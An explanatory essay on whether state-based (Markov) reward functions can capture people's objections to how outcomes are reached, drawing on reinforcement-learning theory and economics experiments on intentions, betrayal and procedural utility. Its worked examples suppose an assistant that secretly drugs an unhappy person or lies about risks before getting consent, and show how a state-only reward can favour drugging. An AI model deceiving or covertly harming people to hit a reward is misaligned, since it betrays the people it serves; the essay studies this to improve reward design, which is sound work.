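# Can state-based reward functions capture human objections to how outcomes are reached?

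## What is a state-based reward, and when does it express a preference?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a robot learning to walk might get a small reward for every centimetre it moves forward. The designer chooses these numbers, and the training process has no other information about what the designer wants.

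In most systems trained with rewards, the reward depends on the current state, or at most on the latest step. People often also care about how that state was reached. Someone can be pleased with a new job and still resent the lie that got them to apply for it. This is a process objection, a preference against the way an outcome came about that remains even if another route would have led to exactly the same outcome. Whether a reward like this can capture such objections is partly a question about people and partly about mathematics, and the mathematical part requires a few definitions.

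### The formal model

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each describing the world at one moment, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future, but it can leave out other things about the past that a person might object to.

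A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks one particular action in a given state, and stationary if the rule stays the same over time. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the complete sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

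G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to G. Most environments involve chance, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average of G over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. Training searches for a policy with a high J. Because J assigns one number to each policy, it also ranks all policies.

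The reward in the formula, R(s, a, s'), depends on the current state, the action and the state that follows. Many authors use R(s, a), which leaves out the next state, or R(s), which depends on the current state alone. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) count all three as Markov rewards and exclude only rewards that depend on earlier history. This grouping is convenient, but the differences between the three forms vary greatly in size.

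R(s, a, s') is no more expressive than R(s, a) as long as the environment stays the same, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains for a closely related model. The longer form can always be replaced by its average over the possible next states. Suppose a piece of advice leaves a person content four times in five, for a reward of 1, and upset one time in five, for a reward of −1. The average is 0.6, and a flat reward of 0.6 for giving the advice produces the same expected return for every policy. Designers may still find the longer form easier to write, because they rarely know the transition probabilities. Averaging over next states does not turn R(s, a) into R(s), however, and the difference between those two forms is the one that matters for process objections.

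### Two routes to the same state

Suppose an assistant looks after an unhappy person. A model of this situation has two states, "unhappy" and "content". While the person is unhappy, the assistant can help them, secretly drug them, or wait. Helping and drugging both lead to "content" at the next step, and waiting changes nothing. Once content, the person stays content, and the state does not record how they got there.

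Let R(s) be 1 for "content" and 0 for "unhappy", with γ = 0.9. Helping gives a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Drugging gives the same rewards at the same steps, so its return is also 9. The two returns are equal whatever values the designer gives the two states, because both routes pass through the same states at the same times. The person may care a great deal which of the two happened, but no R(s) in this model can reflect that.

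The state-only reward can produce a worse result than a tie. Suppose helping is harder than drugging, and each attempt to help works only half the time. If the assistant keeps trying until it succeeds, the expected return of helping falls to about 8.2. The return of drugging stays at 9, so the state-only reward now favours drugging.

R(s, a) repairs this. Keep the reward of 1 for each content step and subtract a penalty whenever the assistant takes the drugging action. With a penalty of 5, drugging returns 4 and helping still returns 9. Any penalty above 0 puts reliable helping first, and anything above about 0.8 does the same for the kind that fails half the time. The repair works because the objection attaches to a single act and the model has a name for that act. (A designer could instead split "content" into two states, one of which records the drugging. That changes the description of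 the world and leaves R(s) as it was, and it has costs of its own.)

### The reward hypothesis

The practice of stating goals as rewards rests on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number. If the hypothesis is right, such a signal must be able to capture objections to lying and drugging, since these are surely among people's purposes.

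Sutton's sentence leaves open what the signal may depend on, which matters a lot. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a preference over histories, meaning full records of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. It then assumes the four classical axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the person can compare any two options, never prefers in a circle, keeps a preference when both options gain the same chance of some other result, and for any middling option can name a gamble between a better and a worse one that is equally good. Given these axioms, there is a utility function u that scores whole histories. If the reward at each step is the change in u which that step brought about, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, and the hypothesis holds trivially. However,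 computing this reward can require remembering everything that has happened.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility it amounts to

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is one step, h is whatever follows it, and the discount may vary from step to step. An early step can add or subtract a fixed amount, and it can shrink the importance of what comes later. It can never reverse which of two continuations is better. A flat dislike of drugging satisfies the condition. Now take someone who wants a confession from an assistant that has drugged them, and would find the same confession baffling from one that has not. That preference breaks the condition, because the better continuation depends on the earlier act.

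Researchers disagree about the reward hypothesis. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate assume the reward is Markovian and reject the hypothesis because no such reward captures some natural tasks. Bowling and colleagues list the conditions under which it holds rather than calling it true or false. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) include it among the dogmas that have shaped the field. They disagree less about the mathematics than the titles suggest. The remaining dispute is over whether a wish that violates the conditions counts as a goal, and it is hard to see why the wish for a confession should not.

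### Two tests of expression

The word "express" needs a definition because reward numbers mean little by themselves. Doubling every reward in the drugging example, for instance, doesn't change any comparison between policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and a reward function gets its meaning from the preference over behaviour it refers to. Matching reward functions to preferences requires a rule, and two are common.

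Under the optimal-policy test, the preference is for a single best policy, and a reward expresses it if that policy has the highest expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in an appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this test is easy to pass, because any deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward. One such reward is 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. Following the policy returns 0, and no policy can return more, so it is optimal.

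This recipe needs a reward that depends on the action. With R(s), a designer can at best make helping and drugging both optimal in the drugging example. Counting such ties as success would make the test trivial, since a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal. Requiring the desired policy to be the only optimal one avoids this, though the test is still easy to pass. One exception, as Abel and colleagues pointed out in 2021, is that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The policy must also be deterministic. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that policy is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

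The ranking test is far more demanding. Here the preference is a policy ordering, a ranking of all policies from better to worse, and a reward expresses it only if J produces the same ranking. Most results showing that Markov rewards cannot express some preference use this test. Skalse and Abate also mainly use it, because finding the optimal policy in a complex environment is often impossible. Training a robot, for example, produces one of many imperfect controllers, and the reward has to rank those correctly too. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever.

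The drugging example has the same gap. The table gives the return of three policies under four rewards, assuming that γ is 0.9 and helping always works.

| Reward | Help | Drug | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each content step | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The same, with a penalty of 5 for drugging | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with a penalty of 12 for drugging | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 for the prescribed action (help), −1 for any other | 0 | −1 | −10 |

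Suppose the person most wants help, would tolerate waiting, and considers secret drugging the worst option. Every reward in the table except the plain state-only one makes helping the unique optimum, but only the penalty of 12 also ranks waiting above drugging. The 0 and −1 recipe gets that comparison badly wrong because it penalizes waiting at every step but drugging only once. If training under this reward stopped short of the optimum, a policy that drugs the person would score well above one that leaves them alone.

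The penalty has to exceed 9, a threshold that depends on the environment and the discount factor but not on how much the person minds. If γ rises to 0.99, permanent contentment is worth 99, and a penalty of 12 again leaves drugging far ahead of waiting. To get the ranking right, a designer therefore has to know a good deal about where the system will run. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that, for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments but no single reward suits them all.

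The ranking test may well be stricter than the argument for it supports. Imperfect training is a reason to rank correctly the policies that training might plausibly produce, but not all policies, and few people have a view on every pair. Abel and colleagues consider intermediate tests. One uses a partial ranking. Another divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and requires every acceptable policy to beat every unacceptable one, though the acceptable ones may differ among themselves. If helping and waiting are acceptable and drugging is not, the penalty of 12 passes and the penalty of 5 fails. If only helping is acceptable, both pass. A proof that no Markov reward reproduces someone's full ranking shows that any such reward gets at least one comparison wrong. The harm depends on which comparison is wrong, so some Markov reward might still lead to behaviour the person could accept.

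## Do people object to how an outcome was reached, apart from the outcome?

The drugging example assumed that the person would mind the drug even if it left them exactly as content as honest help would have. Most people would probably agree. In ordinary life, though, bad processes and bad outcomes tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one people object to. For example, a recruiter who lies about a job is usually hiding something wrong with it. To separate the two, an experimenter has to hold the outcome fixed and vary only how it comes about. Economists have run several such experiments with small sums of money. In most of them, people cared about the process, although one of the best-known results is disputed.

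### Two meanings of "outcome"

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the choice came about, who made it and what else was on offer. His example is a garden party with one very comfortable chair. A guest may be delighted if the host steers them to it, yet leave it alone if the choice is theirs, because rushing for the best seat is bad manners. Both cases offer the same culmination outcome, sitting in the comfortable chair, but the guest avoids the comprehensive outcome in which they chose it themselves.

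Sen did not regard this as irrational. The guest can rank comprehensive outcomes consistently and pick the best available one, as standard theory requires. The behaviour looks inconsistent only to an observer who records nothing but who sat where. In another of Sen's examples, a polite person takes an apple from a bowl that holds two but takes nothing when only one is left. No single ranking of "apple" against "nothing" explains both choices. Like the observer who records only the seating, the two-state model of the unhappy person leaves out how the outcome was reached.

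### Punishing a person and excusing the dice

In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) tested whether people will pay to act on an objection to how an outcome was reached. They had 112 students in Zurich play a two-person game, once each. Both players start with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. Player A either takes up to 6 points from player B or gives B up to 6, and the experimenters triple any gift. B can then reward A by giving points back or punish A by spending points, each of which takes three points from A. The game ends there, so a purely self-interested B would do nothing.

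In one version A chose the move, and in the other an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to decide it. The researchers set the odds of the dice to match the choices of real players in an earlier experiment, and they showed B those odds in both versions. Otherwise, B might have been angry at unfair dice.

When A chose to take 6 points, the B players made A lose 8.09 points on average. When a dice roll decided that A would take 6 points, the average loss was 1.43. The median B player spent 3 points to take 9 from A when A had chosen, and did nothing when the dice had decided. B players also rewarded A for a gift of 6 points, by an average of 6.55 points if A had chosen to give it and 1.39 if the dice had decided it.

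The outcome still affected B's response when dice determined A's move. On the researchers' fitted line, each extra point in A's move raised B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and by 0.3 when the dice did, so about a quarter of the reaction remained without any intention behind the move. People also differed considerably. When the dice chose, 30% of the B players never rewarded or punished A, whereas all of them did so at least once when A chose.

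The design may exaggerate the gap, because B had to commit to a response to every possible move before learning which one A had made. A referee suggested that people may get angry at bad luck only after it happens. This is plausible, but the effect would have to be large to explain a difference of more than five to one.

In a related experiment published in 2003, the same researchers had a proposer suggest how to divide 10 points, which a responder could accept or reject, leaving both players with nothing. They changed only the alternative that the proposer turned down. Responders rejected an offer of 8 points for the proposer and 2 for themselves 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered an equal split, and 9% of the time when the only alternative was 10 for the proposer and 0 for the responder. The offer was the same in both cases, so responders were judging it by the alternative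 that the proposer had turned down.

### Betrayal and bad luck

If people mind betrayal itself, they should want better odds to risk betrayal than to risk bad luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured this by offering people a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. They asked each person for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the gamble. Someone who cares only about average winnings would answer about 0.29.

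In the trust version, a stranger chose between sharing equally, so that both people got $15, and keeping $22, which left the first person $8. In a second version, a draw of marbles decided between the same payments to both people. A third version had no second person. To give up a certain $10, people on average demanded at least a 0.54 chance of getting $15 in the trust version, 0.32 in the second and 0.37 in the third. The gamble therefore had to be worth an average of $11.78 in the trust version, compared with $10.24 in the second. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found in *Betrayal Aversion* that demands were generally higher in the trust version across six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

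Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to a betrayal cost, a loss beyond the money. They admit that their data fit other explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control or of depending on someone's kindness.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, raise a more serious problem. Nobody in these games knew the actual odds, and people often treat unknown odds differently from known ones (economists call this an ambiguity attitude). Bohnet and her co-authors had argued that such attitudes could not affect the answers, since a rational person names the same minimum probability whatever they guess the true odds to be. Li and colleagues point out that this holds only for people who follow expected utility theory, which most people do not.

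They then tested 248 students in Rotterdam. Some bet on a card with a hidden mark, some on which snack a partner would pick, and some on whether a partner would be generous or selfish in a trust game. For each bet, the researchers found the known probability of winning that the student considered equally good. On the resulting index, where 0 is neutral and a positive number means aversion to ambiguity, the averages were 0.07 for the card, 0.01 for the snack and −0.05 for the trust game. The students were averse to ambiguity about the card but not to ambiguity about a partner, whether or not betrayal was possible. Two earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite also found no betrayal aversion.

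This index might not detect an aversion to betrayal even if people have one. It averages over bets that pay when the partner is generous and bets that pay when the partner is selfish, so it measures how people feel about uncertainty over a partner's choice, and only indirectly how they feel about betrayal. Still, the objection to the original method holds, and the 0.54 is weak evidence on its own.

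*Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) avoids much of the problem by comparing two conditions in which other people's choices determine the payment. An investor can split $10 equally with a partner or trust the partner with $30. The partner then either shares the $30 equally or keeps $28 and leaves the investor $2. When the payment depended on their own partner's decision, 65.4% of investors trusted. In the other condition, the computer paid investors according to a decision drawn at random from all the partners' decisions. The odds were the same, but an investor who got $2 could not tell whether their own partner was to blame, and 92.0% trusted. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* (Aimone and Houser, 2012), which first reported this comparison, found that investors invested about a third less when they might learn of a betrayal.

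### Having a say

These games last less than an hour and involve little money. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) presents evidence from ordinary life, using surveys and field studies of work, politics and the courts. Procedural utility is the well-being people get from how institutions make decisions and treat them, apart from what the decisions bring. In one of the studies, people whose lawsuits had gone to arbitration could accept the award or insist on a trial. The size of the award affected their decision, but how fair they thought the procedure was affected it more. Self-employed people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland also report more satisfaction with their work than employees with similar pay and hours. Neither finding isolates the effect of procedure as well as a laboratory experiment could. Self-employment, for instance, has many other advantages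 that surveys do not record.

Switzerland offers a better comparison. Its cantons differ in how much power they give citizens to launch and vote on initiatives and referendums. Foreign residents live with the resulting policies but can't vote. If these rights improved lives only through better policies, citizens and foreigners should benefit about equally. In a survey of more than 6,000 residents, both groups were more satisfied with their lives where the rights were stronger, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. At face value, about two thirds of the citizens' gain comes from having a say rather than from better policies.

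Taken at face value, the estimate is probably too high. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, acknowledge that the calculation works only if cantons do not systematically favour citizens over foreigners, and voters may well choose policies that benefit themselves. There are also only 26 cantons, so the 6,000 interviews contain much less independent information about political rights than 6,000 independent observations would. Frey and Stutzer also found that having the right to participate was associated with higher well-being, while actual participation was not. This finding bears more directly on process objections, since people seem to value the option to participate even when they don't use it.

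*Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* reports experiments in which people who had chosen for themselves were more satisfied with the money they won, but no more satisfied when they lost.

### Do people mind deception only because it predicts harm?

Most of these findings are compatible with the view that people dislike betrayal and deception only because of what usually follows, but the one-shot games count against the simplest version of it, in which people object to a lie because someone who lies once will probably cheat again. The Zurich players paid to punish even though they had no future dealings with A to protect. Aimone and Houser's investors faced the same monetary odds in both conditions.

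A more plausible version treats the dislike as a habit. Anger at cheats is useful in a small community, and people bring it into a laboratory where it isn't. This may well explain where the preference came from, but a preference can outlive its original use and still be a preference. People probably like sweetness because sugar was once a source of scarce calories, and someone who drinks a diet cola still wants the sweetness. The habit version would be more plausible if people dropped the objection once they understood that it no longer protected them. In the Zurich game, B had to answer control questions correctly before playing, so the objection persisted despite at least that much understanding.

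Hurt feelings are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the hurt of discovering a betrayal is itself an outcome. Aimone and Houser's results fit this explanation well. Their investors were mostly willing to risk a partner's betrayal as long as they would never find out about it. The partners may have reasoned similarly. When they had no reason to think that investors would be kept from finding out, 66.3% of them kept the $28, compared with 85.3% when everyone knew that investors could not find out. If people object only to the hurt feelings, a deception that nobody discovers harms nobody, and a person drugged by an assistant that is never caught has no reason to complain.

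The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment against this conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine can give a person any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Once inside, they believe the experience is real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, which they would have no reason to do if feelings were all that mattered. He argued that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and that the machine provides only the feeling of having done so.

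However, refusing the machine also means keeping the life one has, and people tend to prefer what they already have (status quo bias). The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine, and that they could now leave. If people cared most about contact with reality, nearly all of them should choose to leave. Only about half did when told nothing about their real life outside. Nearly nine in ten stayed when told they were really in a high-security prison, and again only about half left when told they were really a rich artist in Monaco.

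So part of the usual reaction to Nozick's machine is probably attachment to the familiar, which makes his argument weaker than it first appears. The argument still has some support, because about half of the students were willing to swap a life they knew for one they knew only to be real, even though status quo bias should have pushed them the other way. Curiosity may explain some of this willingness. On balance, the evidence suggests that many people care about deception beyond its effects on their money and mood, though the strength of this concern varies widely and some people may not have it.

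### Why game theorists let beliefs into the payoffs

The Zurich players responded to what they thought A intended. Standard game theory has trouble representing this because it attaches a fixed payoff to each way a game can end. An analyst can describe an ending by the full sequence of moves that led to it, and give a low payoff to every sequence that contains a hated move. But in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed that even this leaves out emotions such as surprise, which depend on what someone expected.

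In one of their examples, only one person moves. She sends a friend either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. Let q be the probability of flowers that she thinks he expects. A simple way to write her payoffs is

u(flowers) = 1 − q and u(chocolates) = q

In equilibrium, everyone's expectations are correct. If she were certain to send flowers, he would expect them (q = 1), and she would rather send chocolates. She can't be certain to send chocolates either, for the same reason. The only equilibrium is for her to send each with probability one half, so q = 1/2.

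Fixed payoffs cannot reproduce this. If flowers are worth x to her and chocolates y, she does best by sending whichever is worth more, and if x equals y she can send either every time. When payoffs are fixed and only one person moves, there is always an equilibrium in which that person doesn't randomize. The surprise game has no such equilibrium, so her payoff has to depend on her beliefs about his beliefs.

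Theories of fairness soon included the idea. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, and in a later version by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger for games in which players take turns, people return kindness and unkindness, and whether a move counts as kind depends on what the players believe. People in these models respond only to intentions, so Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model predicts no reaction to a move chosen by dice. Since B did react a little, Falk and colleagues favour models in which people care about both intentions and who ends up with what.

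Preferences can also depend on what somebody would have done. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) describes a person whose discussion with a friend, Barbara, is going badly. The person can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If they stay, Barbara will either shout or make her point without raising her voice. Someone who has decided to leave might slam the door if they think Barbara would have shouted, and close it quietly if they think she would not. Barbara does neither once they leave, so a complete record of the evening would include the slammed door but not the shouting that the person expected.

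In this literature, consequentialism is the view that a person judges an act solely by its possible consequences. The door-slammer violates it if consequences include only what actually happens. Perea therefore lets the list of consequences vary from person to person. The example has four possible consequences if only actual events count. If what Barbara would have done also counts, there are six, and the door-slammer is a consequentialist. Sen's comprehensive outcomes include the process as well as the result, and Perea's consequences can also include things that never took place.

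The manoeuvre always succeeds because the list can include anything a person cares about, which makes it look like mere relabelling. Frey and colleagues reply to the same complaint about procedural utility that a category is worth having if it organizes the evidence, as transaction costs did in economics. The problem for someone designing a reward is that no sensor or log could have recorded Barbara's unspoken words, whether or not they count as a consequence.

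Perea also shows that someone may rank their options entirely by the probabilities of various consequences and still have preferences that can't be represented by assigning one utility to each consequence. Such an assignment requires strengths of preference to add up, so that the preference for x over y plus the preference for y over z equals the preference for x over z. Perea's counterexample has three players who observe past moves imperfectly. Under some further assumptions, the problem disappears when everyone sees every move, or when there are only two players and both have good memories.

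### Five kinds of process objection

The examples of the guest, the dice, the unused vote and the slammed door involve different kinds of facts besides the final result. A reward function can depend only on facts its inputs contain, so it helps to sort objections to process by the facts they depend on.

1. An act. A man objects to his sister reading his diary, whatever she does with what she learns. The objection attaches to a single identifiable step.
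2. A combination of acts over time. A head of department signs a decision and then asks the staff for their views. Signing is fine and so is asking, but the staff object to the order.
3. The absence of a real alternative. A voter objects to a ballot with one name on it, even though she would have chosen that candidate from a list of ten. Her complaint is about what she could not have done.
4. Someone's belief or intention. A tourist who gets wrong directions forgives a local who was mistaken and resents one who lied. The words and the detour may be identical.
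5. A change in the person who judges. A sect spends a year persuading a recruit to give up his old friends, and he is now glad that he did. He would have been appalled a year earlier, and it is unclear which of his two verdicts should count.

One event can raise several of these objections. A person who learns that an assistant has secretly drugged them may object to the act, to having had no chance to refuse, to the assistant's intention to hide it from them, and to the drug's effect on their judgement. A penalty on the drugging action addresses all four objections only if the assistant has no other way to do what the person objects to.

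## Which objections can no Markov reward express?

A penalty on the drugging action works because people object to that single act. Many objections apply to an act only when it follows another. For example, people usually like to be asked for their consent, but a request that follows a lie may be worse than no request at all. If the state doesn't record the lie, no Markov reward can express this preference.

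### The consent example

An assistant recruits volunteers for a medical study. It first describes the risks, either truthfully or dishonestly. Both lead to the same state, m, in which the description is over and the volunteer is willing to sign. The assistant then either asks for consent, and gets it, or stops. Either action ends the episode.

The volunteer values truth followed by consent at 1. If the assistant stops, the conversation has no consequences, so the volunteer values it at 0 whether or not the assistant lied. The volunteer values a lie followed by consent at −1, because they have agreed to risks that the assistant hid from them.

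Suppose some Markov reward produced the same ranking. Telling the truth and then asking has a return of R(start, truth) + γR(m, ask). Telling the truth and then stopping has a return of R(start, truth) + γR(m, stop). The volunteer prefers to be asked after the truth, so

R(m, ask) > R(m, stop)

After a lie the volunteer prefers the assistant to stop, and the same comparison gives

R(m, stop) > R(m, ask)

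These can't both be true, so no such reward exists. Using R(s, a, s') doesn't help, because what happens after m doesn't depend on how the assistant got there.

By contrast, a Markov reward can easily express the preference of someone who minds every lie equally, whatever follows it. A reward of 1 for asking and −2 for lying is enough, with γ set to 1 because there are only two steps.

| | Truth, then ask | Truth, then stop | Lie, then stop | Lie, then ask |
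|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Someone with a flat dislike of lies | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The two people disagree only about a lie that leads to nothing, but that is enough to make the volunteer's preference impossible to express with a Markov reward. After a lie, consent still adds 1 for the person with the flat dislike, but it subtracts 1 for the volunteer.

A designer who has to use a Markov reward for the volunteer anyway must accept one of two mistakes. If asking for consent earns more than stopping, the reward favours asking even after a lie, but if stopping earns more, the assistant stops even after telling the truth and never recruits anyone. The reward in the second row of the table has the first problem. That is probably the better choice, because telling the truth and then getting consent still has the highest return, so a perfectly trained assistant would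 never lie and the mistake would not affect its behaviour.

It matters if training is imperfect. Suppose the assistant still lies in one conversation out of ten. If it always asks for consent, the average value to volunteers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If it asked for consent after telling the truth and stopped after lying, the average would be 0.9. But no policy that depends only on the current state can do this, because the state is m in both cases.

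Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use an abstract example with the same structure. Two routes lead into a state, two lead out of it, and the better route out can depend on the route in. They exclude such preferences with an axiom called memorylessness, under which the past never affects preferences between possible futures. They find this reasonable in a Markov world, arguing that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures.

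The consent example casts doubt on this argument. The state m is enough for prediction, because the volunteer will sign either way, but it leaves out what the signature is worth to them. A state designed for prediction may therefore not be good enough for evaluation.

Sometimes the state happens to include the part of the history that a person objects to. In an earlier example, a head of department signed a decision and only then asked the staff for their views. Whether the decision has been signed affects what happens next, so an accurate model would include it in the state. A Markov reward could then penalize asking for views on a signed decision. The difficulty arises when histories that a person values differently lead to the same state. A designer can distinguish them by adding memory to the state, and Haskell (2026) derives the smallest memory that a given set of preferences requires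 in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*.

### Why some sets of acceptable policies are out of reach

Abel and colleagues proved the best-known general result using an example similar to the consent one. They showed that, for each of three kinds of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. The three kinds are the acceptable sets and partial rankings of policies described earlier, and partial rankings of trajectories of a fixed length.

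One example covers all three. It has two states with two actions each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state, a pattern called "exclusive or" (XOR). If 12 stands for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, then 12 and 21 are acceptable, and 11 and 22 are not. If the agent visits each state once, the returns of 12 and 21 have the same sum as the returns of 11 and 22, because each sum contains all four rewards once. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the two unacceptable ones.

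The volunteer's values fail the same check. In two of the histories, the assistant does the right thing in m, either asking after the truth has been told or stopping after a lie. The values of these two histories add up to 1, and the values of the other two add up to −1. Any Markov reward would make these totals equal.

Demands for consistency have this structure too. Pupils may accept a teacher who marks everyone strictly or one who marks everyone leniently, but object to a teacher who marks one pupil strictly and the next leniently. No Markov reward makes both consistent policies better than both inconsistent ones, unless the state records how the teacher marked the previous pupil. A designer could still get behaviour that the pupils accept by rewarding strict marking, but this reward would rank marking everyone leniently below the mixed marking that the pupils object to.

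Such tasks fail for a more general reason, which Abel and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Under any Markov reward, changing the action in a single state can improve any policy that isn't optimal. Repeating such changes leads from any policy to an optimal one, and the expected return never falls along the way. If the first policy is acceptable, all the later ones must be too. The acceptable policies must therefore form a connected group, in which changing the action in one state at a time can lead from any member to any other without passing through an unacceptable policy. In the XOR example, 12 and 21 differ in two states, and both policies between them are unacceptable.

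For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the instruction "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid whose state is its current square. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. Any two of them differ in every square, so a policy that follows one in some squares and the other in the rest violates the instruction.

The result also depends on how strict the task is. Suppose the volunteer wants to rule out consent after a lie and accepts the other three combinations. If those three must all be equally good, no Markov reward works, because equal totals would force the fourth to be just as good. If they may differ, a penalty of 1 for lying and another of 1 for asking is enough. With γ at 1, lying and then asking returns −2, and nothing else returns less than −1. This reward expresses the ban, but its best policy is to tell the truth and never ask, so it would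 recruit no volunteers.

### Checking a task by computer

Abel and colleagues also describe an algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a given task. For each relevant policy, it calculates ρ(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. Since ρ does not depend on the reward, each requirement that one policy have a higher expected return than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin. If that margin is not greater than 0, no Markov reward can express the task.

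In the consent example, two of the inequalities are

γR(m, ask) ≥ γR(m, stop) + ε
γR(m, stop) ≥ γR(m, ask) + ε

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the algorithm would correctly report that no reward works.

If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the task, which usually means it is fast, but a complete ranking of policies can be enormous. Ten states with three actions each already allow 59,049 deterministic policies. The algorithm also requires that rewards can take any value. If only a few values are allowed, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

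Abel and colleagues use an example with two environments to prove that a task may need a different reward in each environment. In both, the agent soon reaches state 1 or state 2, with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps it there and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. This behaviour keeps the agent in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so the reward has to favour a different state in each.

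This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but this example isn't one of them, because a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for the other works in both environments. The example is therefore better evidence against R(s) than against Markov rewards in general. For a known list of environments, the same algorithm can search for a shared reward by combining all their inequalities.

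To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point. The environments were small, with four states and three actions by default. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, which they take as evidence that such tasks are not just contrived corner cases. A reward could express a larger share of the sets when acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value, and a smaller share as the acceptable policies became less alike.

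That is true of random tasks, but we can infer little about human ones from the experiment. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, and each has only eight neighbours, meaning policies that differ from it in exactly one state. By default the acceptable sets contained two policies, and two policies picked at random are neighbours only one time in ten. No Markov reward can express the other pairs, because they are not connected. People don't choose which policies to accept at random, so their sets may be harder or much easier to express than random ones.

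Abel and Ho have since strengthened the theorem to say that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. This is right except in trivial environments, because the XOR pattern can be constructed wherever at least two states offer a choice.

### What inexpressible preferences have in common

The algorithm can test one task at a time, but it doesn't describe inexpressible preferences in general. Temporal γ-indifference, the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, does. A preference that satisfies the other four has a Markov reward if and only if it also satisfies this one. For two possible continuations A and B of a step t, the axiom requires

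u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1.

In the consent example, let A be asking and B stopping. After the truth, the difference on the left is 1 − 0 = 1, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). After a lie, the difference is −1 − 0 = −1, so γ(lie) would have to be negative, which the axiom doesn't allow. Allowing a negative discount would be a bad idea anyway, because it would reverse the value of everything that follows a lie, so that later harm to the volunteer would count in the assistant's favour.

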